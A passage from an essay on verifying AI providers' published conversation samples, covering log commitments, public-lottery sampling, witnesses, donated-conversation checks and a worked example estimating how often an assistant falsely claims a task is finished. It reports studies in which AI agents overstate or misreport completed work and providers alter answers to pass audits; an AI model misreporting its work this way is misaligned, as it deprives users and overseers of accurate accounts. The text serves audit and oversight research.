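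A commitment makes later changes detectable, but it cannot restore what the provider deletes. When a user deletes a chat, the provider would erase the text and the random number and keep only the code. If that record is later drawn for the sample, the provider must report it as missing. Even a small share of missing records can make the number of rare failures very uncertain. Suppose a sample of 100,000 contains 10 known failures and 500 missing records. The true number of failures could be anything from 10 to 510. Drawing the sample within a day or two of the commitment would keep the number of missing records low.

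The most serious limitation is that a hash tree cannot show whether the provider logged every conversation. A tree built from 97 million conversations looks just as valid if there were really 100 million. Temporary chats may leave no record, and a provider could keep less data from its riskiest products. Billing systems and server counters can help because they count requests without storing the text. If they showed 3 per cent more conversations than the tree contained, the provider would have to explain the difference. But they could not reveal the loss of one conversation in 10,000, because ordinary counting errors would probably be larger.

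### Drawing the sample with public randomness

Once the log is fixed, the provider still must not choose the sample. Computers usually draw random samples using a starting number called a seed. A provider that picked its own seed could try 1,000 of them. If samples contained ten failures on average, it would have a 94 per cent chance of finding a sample with two or fewer.

The seed should therefore come from a public event that happens after the commitment and that nobody involved can control, such as a national lottery draw named in the plan. Software hashes the seed with each record's number and selects the 100,000 records with the lowest hashes. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same list. If the provider oversamples suspicious conversations, it must also commit to the classifier's scores before the draw, because changing a score would change that record's chance of selection.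 This procedure defeats the method of Fukuchi and colleagues, which works only if the provider selects the records.

A public list creates a problem for differential privacy, because the low noise in a release such as OpenAI Signals depends on keeping secret which records were sampled. The provider can solve this by committing to a secret key before the lottery, then combining the key with the winning numbers to draw the sample. The provider cannot steer the result because it fixes the key before it knows the numbers, and outsiders cannot work out the list without the key. Someone trustworthy then has to receive the key and repeat the draw to check it.

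The same order of events protects the labels. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that changes its answers to pass a fairness test. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, the company can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers (0.01 × 200). The paper's protocol requires the company to answer for a much larger set of people before the audit. The auditor then looks up some of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones were looked up, so the company has to change answers throughout the larger set to be reasonably sure of passing.

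To catch a company that does this, the auditor also includes some cases whose correct answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection with 50 such cases in several public datasets. For racial differences in a set of criminal risk scores, hiding the answers that the auditor looked up raised the chance from 68 to 90 per cent. For differences between languages in a hate-speech dataset, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent, because the company needed to change few answers.

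The provider could commit to the judge's label for every conversation in a sample before a second public draw chooses which conversations human reviewers read. This would prevent the provider from correcting only the labels it knew reviewers would check. As in the hate-speech dataset, a small random check would probably miss a few false labels among 100,000, so reviewers should concentrate on conversations that another judge or classifier has flagged.

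### The witness, the exclusion log and the schedule

Some of these steps need an independent witness who can see private records. This could be a regulator, a university or an evaluator. The witness would hold the secret key, repeat the draw and check that each published record matches the committed one. The witness should be free to publicly refuse to certify the release, but may be reluctant to do so if it depends on the provider for fees or future access. Even a witness willing to refuse can inspect only the systems that the provider reveals.

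The witness is particularly useful for checking redactions, because they could easily hide a rare failure. In Anthropic's pilot, redactions affected groups covering about 3 to 4 per cent of conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations is roughly 300 to 400 times rarer than that. The provider would list every exclusion and redaction with the record's number, the rule it applied and the reason, and would count the failures before removing anything.

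A witness could read a random sample of the withheld records to check whether the reasons given for withholding them were true. If the witness found no unjustified redactions in 60 checks, up to 5 per cent of the redactions could still be unjustified, by the rule of three. To keep redactions from distorting the failure count, the witness should also read every withheld record that the judge has flagged, since there will usually be few of them.

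A fixed schedule prevents a provider from publishing only in good months, because people will notice a missing release. Sampling every day also prevents it from using a more cautious model only during an audited week. Repeated releases matter because a provider can change its model after an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that must keep the answers it has already given but may change any others. A large language model could keep its answers to the audited prompts and behave differently elsewhere, so one good result is weak evidence about later months.

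A voluntary release schedule has little force. A provider that expects the next quarter's sample to look bad could end the programme and cite cost as the reason. Readers might suspect the real motive, but only a law or a contract could make the provider continue.

### Cryptographic proofs over private data

If a provider is unwilling to let any witness see its data, zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial alternative. They let someone prove that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing the data behind it. Godinot and colleagues mention several such systems for auditing machine learning. One lets outsiders audit a model without seeing the model or its data, and another certifies that a deployed model has been fair to the people it was used on.

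In a release of conversations, the provider could prove that it had selected the right records from the committed log, added up the committed labels, applied the correct weights and added the privacy noise honestly. The last proof matters because a provider that could choose the noise could use it to tilt the result. If the noise on a count of 10 failures has a standard deviation of 1.4, the provider might subtract 3 and attribute the lower figure to chance. The noise should come from the secret key and the public random number, so that the provider cannot choose it.

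Proving that the judge model ran correctly is much harder, because a proof requires far more computation than the original task and a language model already performs billions of operations for each word. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods can be expensive and usually need the company's active cooperation. Secure hardware can certify which program ran on which data with less computation, but auditors then have to trust the manufacturer.

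A valid proof shows only that the provider did the stated calculation on the committed data. If the judge's instructions were biased, or the provider never logged its worst conversations, the published rate would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

### Checking the log with donated conversations

Users keep copies of their conversations, so they can find records that a provider left out. After the provider publishes its daily root, a volunteer requests the random number and the codes needed to check a conversation. Software uses these to recompute the root from the conversation and compares the result with the published root. If the two differ, or if the provider cannot supply the codes, the auditor has found a gap.

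Godinot and colleagues use a formula for their known-answer cases that also fits this check:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − q × d)ᵏ

Here d is the share of conversations that the provider dropped, k is the number of donated conversations, and q is the chance that the provider could not tell in advance that a conversation would be checked. If q is 1, each check has probability 1 − d of not finding a dropped conversation, and the probability that all k checks find none is (1 − d)ᵏ.

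| What the provider dropped | Conversations checked | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the log, at random | 300 | 95% |
| Only the failures, at a rate of 0.01% | 300 | 3% |
| Only the failures, at a rate of 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |
| Half of the failures | 10, all known to be failures | 99.9% |

A check of 300 conversations would therefore have easily exposed an error like Facebook's, but it would nearly always miss the removal of rare failures alone. Collecting 30,000 conversations is feasible, since *Bowling with ChatGPT* obtained over 138,000 for $1,500. At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, 138,000 conversations would contain about 14 failures. However, conversations from the same person are not independent checks. If the provider dropped 1 per cent of accounts, 300 donors would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, however many conversations each gave.

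Recruiting people who have already encountered the failure is much more efficient, as the last row of the table shows. Auditors could find them through complaints, doctors or patient groups. These donors would not be representative, so their conversations could not be used to estimate a failure rate. But auditors only need to find out whether the provider kept the records.

The provider must not know who will donate conversations. It might recognise donors who have installed a research tool or exported their data. If it could recognise half of the donated conversations in advance and made sure to keep them, q would be 0.5 and the chance of finding a random 1 per cent gap with 300 checks would fall to 78 per cent. Auditors should therefore recruit donors only after the provider has published the root, or the provider should give every user the necessary codes automatically.

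A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because an extra space in the exported text would change its code, and a user might have donated a conversation from a temporary chat. The provider therefore needs to publish an exact file format, and the witness needs to investigate each mismatch. The rules of the sampling frame cannot explain a missing record, however, because the tree covers the log before any exclusions.

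Researchers have run a similar check on TikTok, which gives academics data through a research interface. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tested the interface against donated data and found content that it did not return, including advertisements and posts from accounts that it excludes. For an earlier study, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), researchers expected over a million videos and received 577,517. TikTok warns that private and deleted videos can reduce the number, but the researchers could not explain why some videos from 2018 were missing, and suspected an internal error. Donated copies let researchers examine specific missing items instead of guessing from a total.

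### Comparing a release with independent panels

Donation checks can show whether the provider kept a record. Panels of users who share their histories can also test whether the published rates are plausible, as the Nielsen panel did for Facebook. The panel has to be large, and the AI Observatory's pooled conversations are too few to measure rare failures. The Rutgers panel, with 3.4 million conversations, would contain about 340 cases of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but its researchers would have to label the assistant's replies as well as the users' messages.

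Panels also differ from the general public, so their figures can disagree with a company's even when the company has left nothing out. The gap between Facebook's original 10 per cent and the panel's 7 per cent was a sign of the missing users, but it could equally have come from differences between mobile and desktop use. Allen and colleagues could rule out this explanation only after Facebook supplied the full data and the two figures matched.

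Auditors can make such comparisons more convincing by recording what they expect before the release appears. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines an auditor who keeps those expectations private. A manipulative provider will try to pass the test by changing as few answers as possible, but because it doesn't know what the auditor considers plausible, its answers may look suspicious. For an AI assistant, the expectation could come from a private panel or from replaying old conversations. WildChat forecasts can be wrong by a factor of about 11, so if one predicted 30 failures per 100,000, a published rate of 1 would justify an investigation, but a provider that halved a true rate of 30 to 15 would escape notice.

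### The privacy cost of checking

Each check exposes some private information or requires the provider to keep it longer. Donated conversations mention relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Auditors can avoid collecting most of this text by letting donors run the checking software on their own devices and send back only whether the conversation was in the log. Auditors then need to read the text only when the check fails or when the study is measuring failure rates.

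Witnesses who read flagged conversations will learn intimate details about strangers. They can work in a secure room and see only the relevant records, but users should know that a witness may read their conversations. Keeping the text until a witness has checked it also conflicts with prompt deletion. If a user deletes a conversation the day before the draw, the deletion should take effect, and the release should count the record as missing.

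A hash tree creates a new risk for users. Today, someone whose chat leaks can plausibly claim that it is fake, but if the leak included the chat's random number and codes, anyone could prove that it matched the provider's log. A blackmailer who broke into Ruth's account could then show that her conversation was real. The provider could reduce this risk by keeping the codes out of ordinary chat exports, supplying them only for a short period after each commitment, and then deleting the random numbers.

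## A complete release worked through with numbers

This example combines the earlier steps in one release. An invented assistant has 100 million chat conversations in June, and its provider wants to publish how often the assistant falsely says a task is finished. It might tell a user that it has corrected every date in a contract when it has corrected only half. All numbers about this assistant, its provider and its users are invented.

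Real assistants do fail this way. Williams and colleagues report that their judge model flagged it in 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, under a definition that also covers false claims to have answered a question. These claims can hide serious mistakes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, working as agents, to review sets of files with planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

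### From the frame statement to the draw

The frame statement defines the quantity as the share of all June conversations in which the assistant explicitly says it has finished something but the record shows it has not. The provider considered limiting the denominator to conversations that contain a task, but a second judge would then have to decide what counts as a task, and its errors would also affect the result.

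The provider counts only explicit false claims, not omissions, because reviewers can check a stated claim against the record more easily than they can decide what the assistant should have disclosed. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents explicitly claimed a complete review they had not done in 35.9 per cent of runs and left the gap unmentioned in another 18.7 per cent. Counting omissions as well would have raised the number of failures in those tests by about half.

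The frame covers every chat on the free and paid consumer plans. It leaves out the company's coding agent, whose records are stored in a separate system. The provider's worst decision was to choose this simpler frame when it could have sampled both systems.

In May the provider publishes its plan, with the definition, the judge's version and instructions, the sample size, the tables and the publication date. Publishing the plan before the results lets readers see what changed in between. For example, the registered plan for Williams and colleagues' forecasting study gave the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when the correct figure was 267.7, an error that favoured their own method. They found and corrected it after seeing the results, and readers can compare the two versions.

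During June, the provider publishes a commitment to each day's log the next day. A single commitment at the end of the month would be less work, but it would give the provider time to delete failures from the logs.

The next lottery result, combined with a secret key fixed before June, then selects one in 1,000 of that day's conversations. This gives a sample of 100,000 by the end of the month. The provider decides against oversampling suspicious conversations because the largest error will come from the judge's false alarms, and oversampling would not reduce it.

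### The judge and the people who check it

A judge model reads each sampled conversation in full, including tool calls and any files the assistant produced. Counting user complaints instead would miss failures that users don't notice or don't report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions but counted only problems that developers objected to in the conversation, so it missed cases where a developer silently fixed the code or never found the fault.

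The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents' reports and records of the work to GPT-6 Astra. It found 60 per cent of the unfaithful claims when asked only to find them, and 87 per cent, with fewer false alarms, when told to check for specific kinds of false claim. The provider therefore publishes the judge's instructions in full.

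It has promised that nobody will read a sampled conversation without the user's permission, so reviewers test the judge on other conversations, from users who have agreed to human review. They assemble 20,000 conversations without the failure, and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent. They also assemble 300 that contain the failure, mostly from complaints, and the judge catches 270, a sensitivity of 0.90.

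The uneven split is deliberate. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human checks:

harmless conversations per failure ≈ (1/reported rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate/(1 − sensitivity))

The judge flags 120 of the 100,000 sampled conversations, a reported rate of 0.12 per cent, so the rule gives a ratio of about 59 harmless conversations to each failure. The provider used a ratio of 67, which is close. If it had split the same number of checks evenly between the two groups, the final margin of error would have been about 0.054 percentage points instead of 0.042.

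### Noise, tables and access

The provider publishes one table for all conversations and three that split them by plan (free or paid), length (short or long) and tool use (with or without). Each table counts flagged and unflagged conversations, so each conversation adds 1 to one cell per table. The provider adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each count, which gives a privacy budget of √2 × 4/3, or about 1.9 per conversation. The published total of 120 includes this noise. The provider rejected exact counts with a minimum group size because attackers can exploit an exact cut-off by planting conversations.

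The release has no table by language, although auditors would like one. A language with 2 per cent of the traffic would have about 2,000 conversations in the sample but only two or three flags, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise.

Software then shows the users whose conversations the judge flagged the exact text and requests permission for the provider to publish it. Thirty users agree. Publishing redacted versions of all the flagged conversations would have given outsiders more to read, but it would have put people at risk of being identified without their consent.

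Finally, the provider keeps the whole sample on a secure server for a year, apart from conversations that users delete. Approved researchers can't read the text, but they can run their own judge there and take away totals. This lets them test whether different instructions would have changed the result. The provider decided not to send copies to universities because each copy would be another place the conversations could leak from.

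### The published figure

The standard correction for judge errors gives:

(0.0012 − 0.0005)/(0.90 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.00078, or 0.078 per cent

Three main sources of error affect this figure. Lee and colleagues' variance formula covers the first two, and the third comes from the privacy noise:

sampling: √(0.0012 × 0.9988/100,000)/0.8995 ≈ 0.012 percentage points

false-positive rate: √(0.0005 × 0.9995/20,000)/0.8995 ≈ 0.018 points

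privacy noise: (3/100,000)/0.8995 ≈ 0.003 points

combined standard error: √(0.012² + 0.018² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.022 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.035 to 0.12 per cent. An estimated 78,000 conversations that month contained a false claim, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 35,000 to 120,000. Uncertainty about the sensitivity adds only 0.0015 points, too little to change the interval.

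If the provider had published the judge's rate with only the sampling error, it would have reported 0.12 per cent with a range of about 0.10 to 0.14. That range looks more precise, but it excludes the corrected estimate.

The 30 published transcripts provide a rough check on the correction, which implies that about 70 of the 120 flags, or 58 per cent, are real failures. Outside readers confirm 18 of the 30, or 60 per cent. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent, and users who agreed to publication may differ from those who didn't.

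The interval also assumes that the judge performs equally well on the sample and on the conversations used to test it. If its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic were 0.08 per cent, the corrected rate would fall to 0.044 per cent. If failures that don't prompt complaints are harder to spot, and the judge catches only 70 per cent of them, the true rate could be about 0.10 per cent.

### What would narrow the interval

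The provider could draw a larger sample, add more human checks or use a larger privacy budget. The table shows the margin of error after each change, assuming the rates stay the same.

| Change to the invented release | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | ±0.042 |
| Double the privacy budget | ±0.042 |
| Add no noise at all | ±0.042 |
| Sample 1 million conversations | ±0.035 |
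| Have the judge label all 100 million | ±0.034 |
| Check 40,000 harmless conversations | ±0.035 |
| Check 100,000 harmless conversations | ±0.029 |
| Have reviewers read all the flagged conversations | ±0.019 |

Weakening the privacy protection barely narrows the interval. Checking another 20,000 harmless conversations narrows it as much as sampling another 900,000. Even labelling every conversation in the month would leave a margin of 0.034 points, because the provider would still be unsure how many flags were false.

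Reading the flagged conversations is by far the best option. If reviewers confirmed 70 of them, the provider could drop the estimated false-positive rate from the calculation, and the interval would narrow to between 0.058 and 0.097 per cent. The reading would take a few days, whereas 20,000 more checks at two minutes each would take about 670 hours. The provider's promise that nobody would read the sample therefore more than doubles the margin of error. The provider could change that policy for future releases and tell users.

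### How the missing agent changes the answer

None of these improvements would correct the sampling frame. Suppose the company's coding agent handles 2 million tasks a month, only 2 per cent of the combined total. If the agent falsely claims completion in 20 per cent of them, that adds 400,000 failures to the 78,000 in chat. The combined rate is then about 0.47 per cent, six times the published figure and almost four times the top of its interval.

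| Agent tasks with a false claim (invented) | Combined rate for chat and agent |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0.47% |
| 37% | 0.80% |

The highest rate in the table comes from real use. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports by coding agents, each from a different, randomly chosen session, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent. Some of these claims were about numbers or explanations, not whether the work was finished. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. If that proportion applies to the random sample, roughly a quarter of the reports overstated success, so 20 per cent is not an extreme assumption. But the developers chose to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

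Other evidence also suggests that false completion is much more common in agents' work than in chat. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, found that agents reported 52 per cent of failed steps as complete without mentioning a problem. Sheahan and Carroll include this failure among the six they consider most relevant to agents.

The provider's interval is still correct for the chats it sampled, but it would be misleading for the provider or a newspaper to describe 0.078 per cent as the rate for the provider's AI as a whole. If agents failed at a rate of just 2.3 per cent, the combined rate would be above the interval.

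A random sample of only a few thousand agent tasks would fix this, because the failure is so common. The provider should publish the agent's rate separately, since a combined figure would hide the difference between the products.

The judge would need the whole task record. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted had not arrived. A judge that saw only the conversation and the test results would probably have believed the agent's report.

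### A checklist for any published sample

An outsider can grade a release with the eleven questions below. The last column applies them to OpenAI Signals, using OpenAI's data dictionary for version 1.0 and its current data page.

| Question | What to look for | OpenAI Signals |
|---|---|---|
| What does the figure measure? | An exact numerator, denominator and unit | Yes: a definition for every table |
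| What is missing from the frame? | Every exclusion, with its size | Partly: names exclusions but gives no sizes |
| Did the provider fix its method in advance? | A dated public plan | No plan described |
| Can outsiders check the draw? | A commitment and public randomness, or a witness | No check described |
| How did it weight the sample? | Selection chances or weights | Yes: daily weights, none above 1.5 |
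| What did the judge look for? | Full instructions | Yes: publishes the prompts |
| How often is the judge wrong? | Error rates with intervals, and a correction | No correction described |
| How uncertain is each figure? | A margin covering sampling, judge and noise | No: tables give only shares or ranks |
| What does the privacy guarantee protect? | The budget and the unit | Yes: a budget of 2 per message |
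| Can anyone outside examine the evidence? | Consented transcripts or controlled access | No: only aggregate figures |
| Does the provider publish regularly? | A schedule that makes gaps visible | Partly: regular updates, but no fixed dates given |

Good answers can be simple. To check the judge's accuracy, for example, Tang and colleagues had two people review 200 of the problems their system had identified, and reported that 93 per cent were genuine, with a 95 per cent interval of 89 to 96.

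An outsider shouldn't combine the answers into a single score, because one bad answer can make a figure unreliable even if all the others are good. The invented release would pass nearly every test, but its sampling frame makes it a poor guide to the company's products as a whole.

Signals does well on definitions and privacy but gives outsiders little means of checking OpenAI's work. This is a modest problem now, since OpenAI has little reason to misstate how many people use ChatGPT for writing, but it would be a serious one if OpenAI published failure rates in the same way. OpenAI could make its work easier to check, without exposing any more conversations, by publishing the number of messages each exclusion removes and adding a margin of error to every share.
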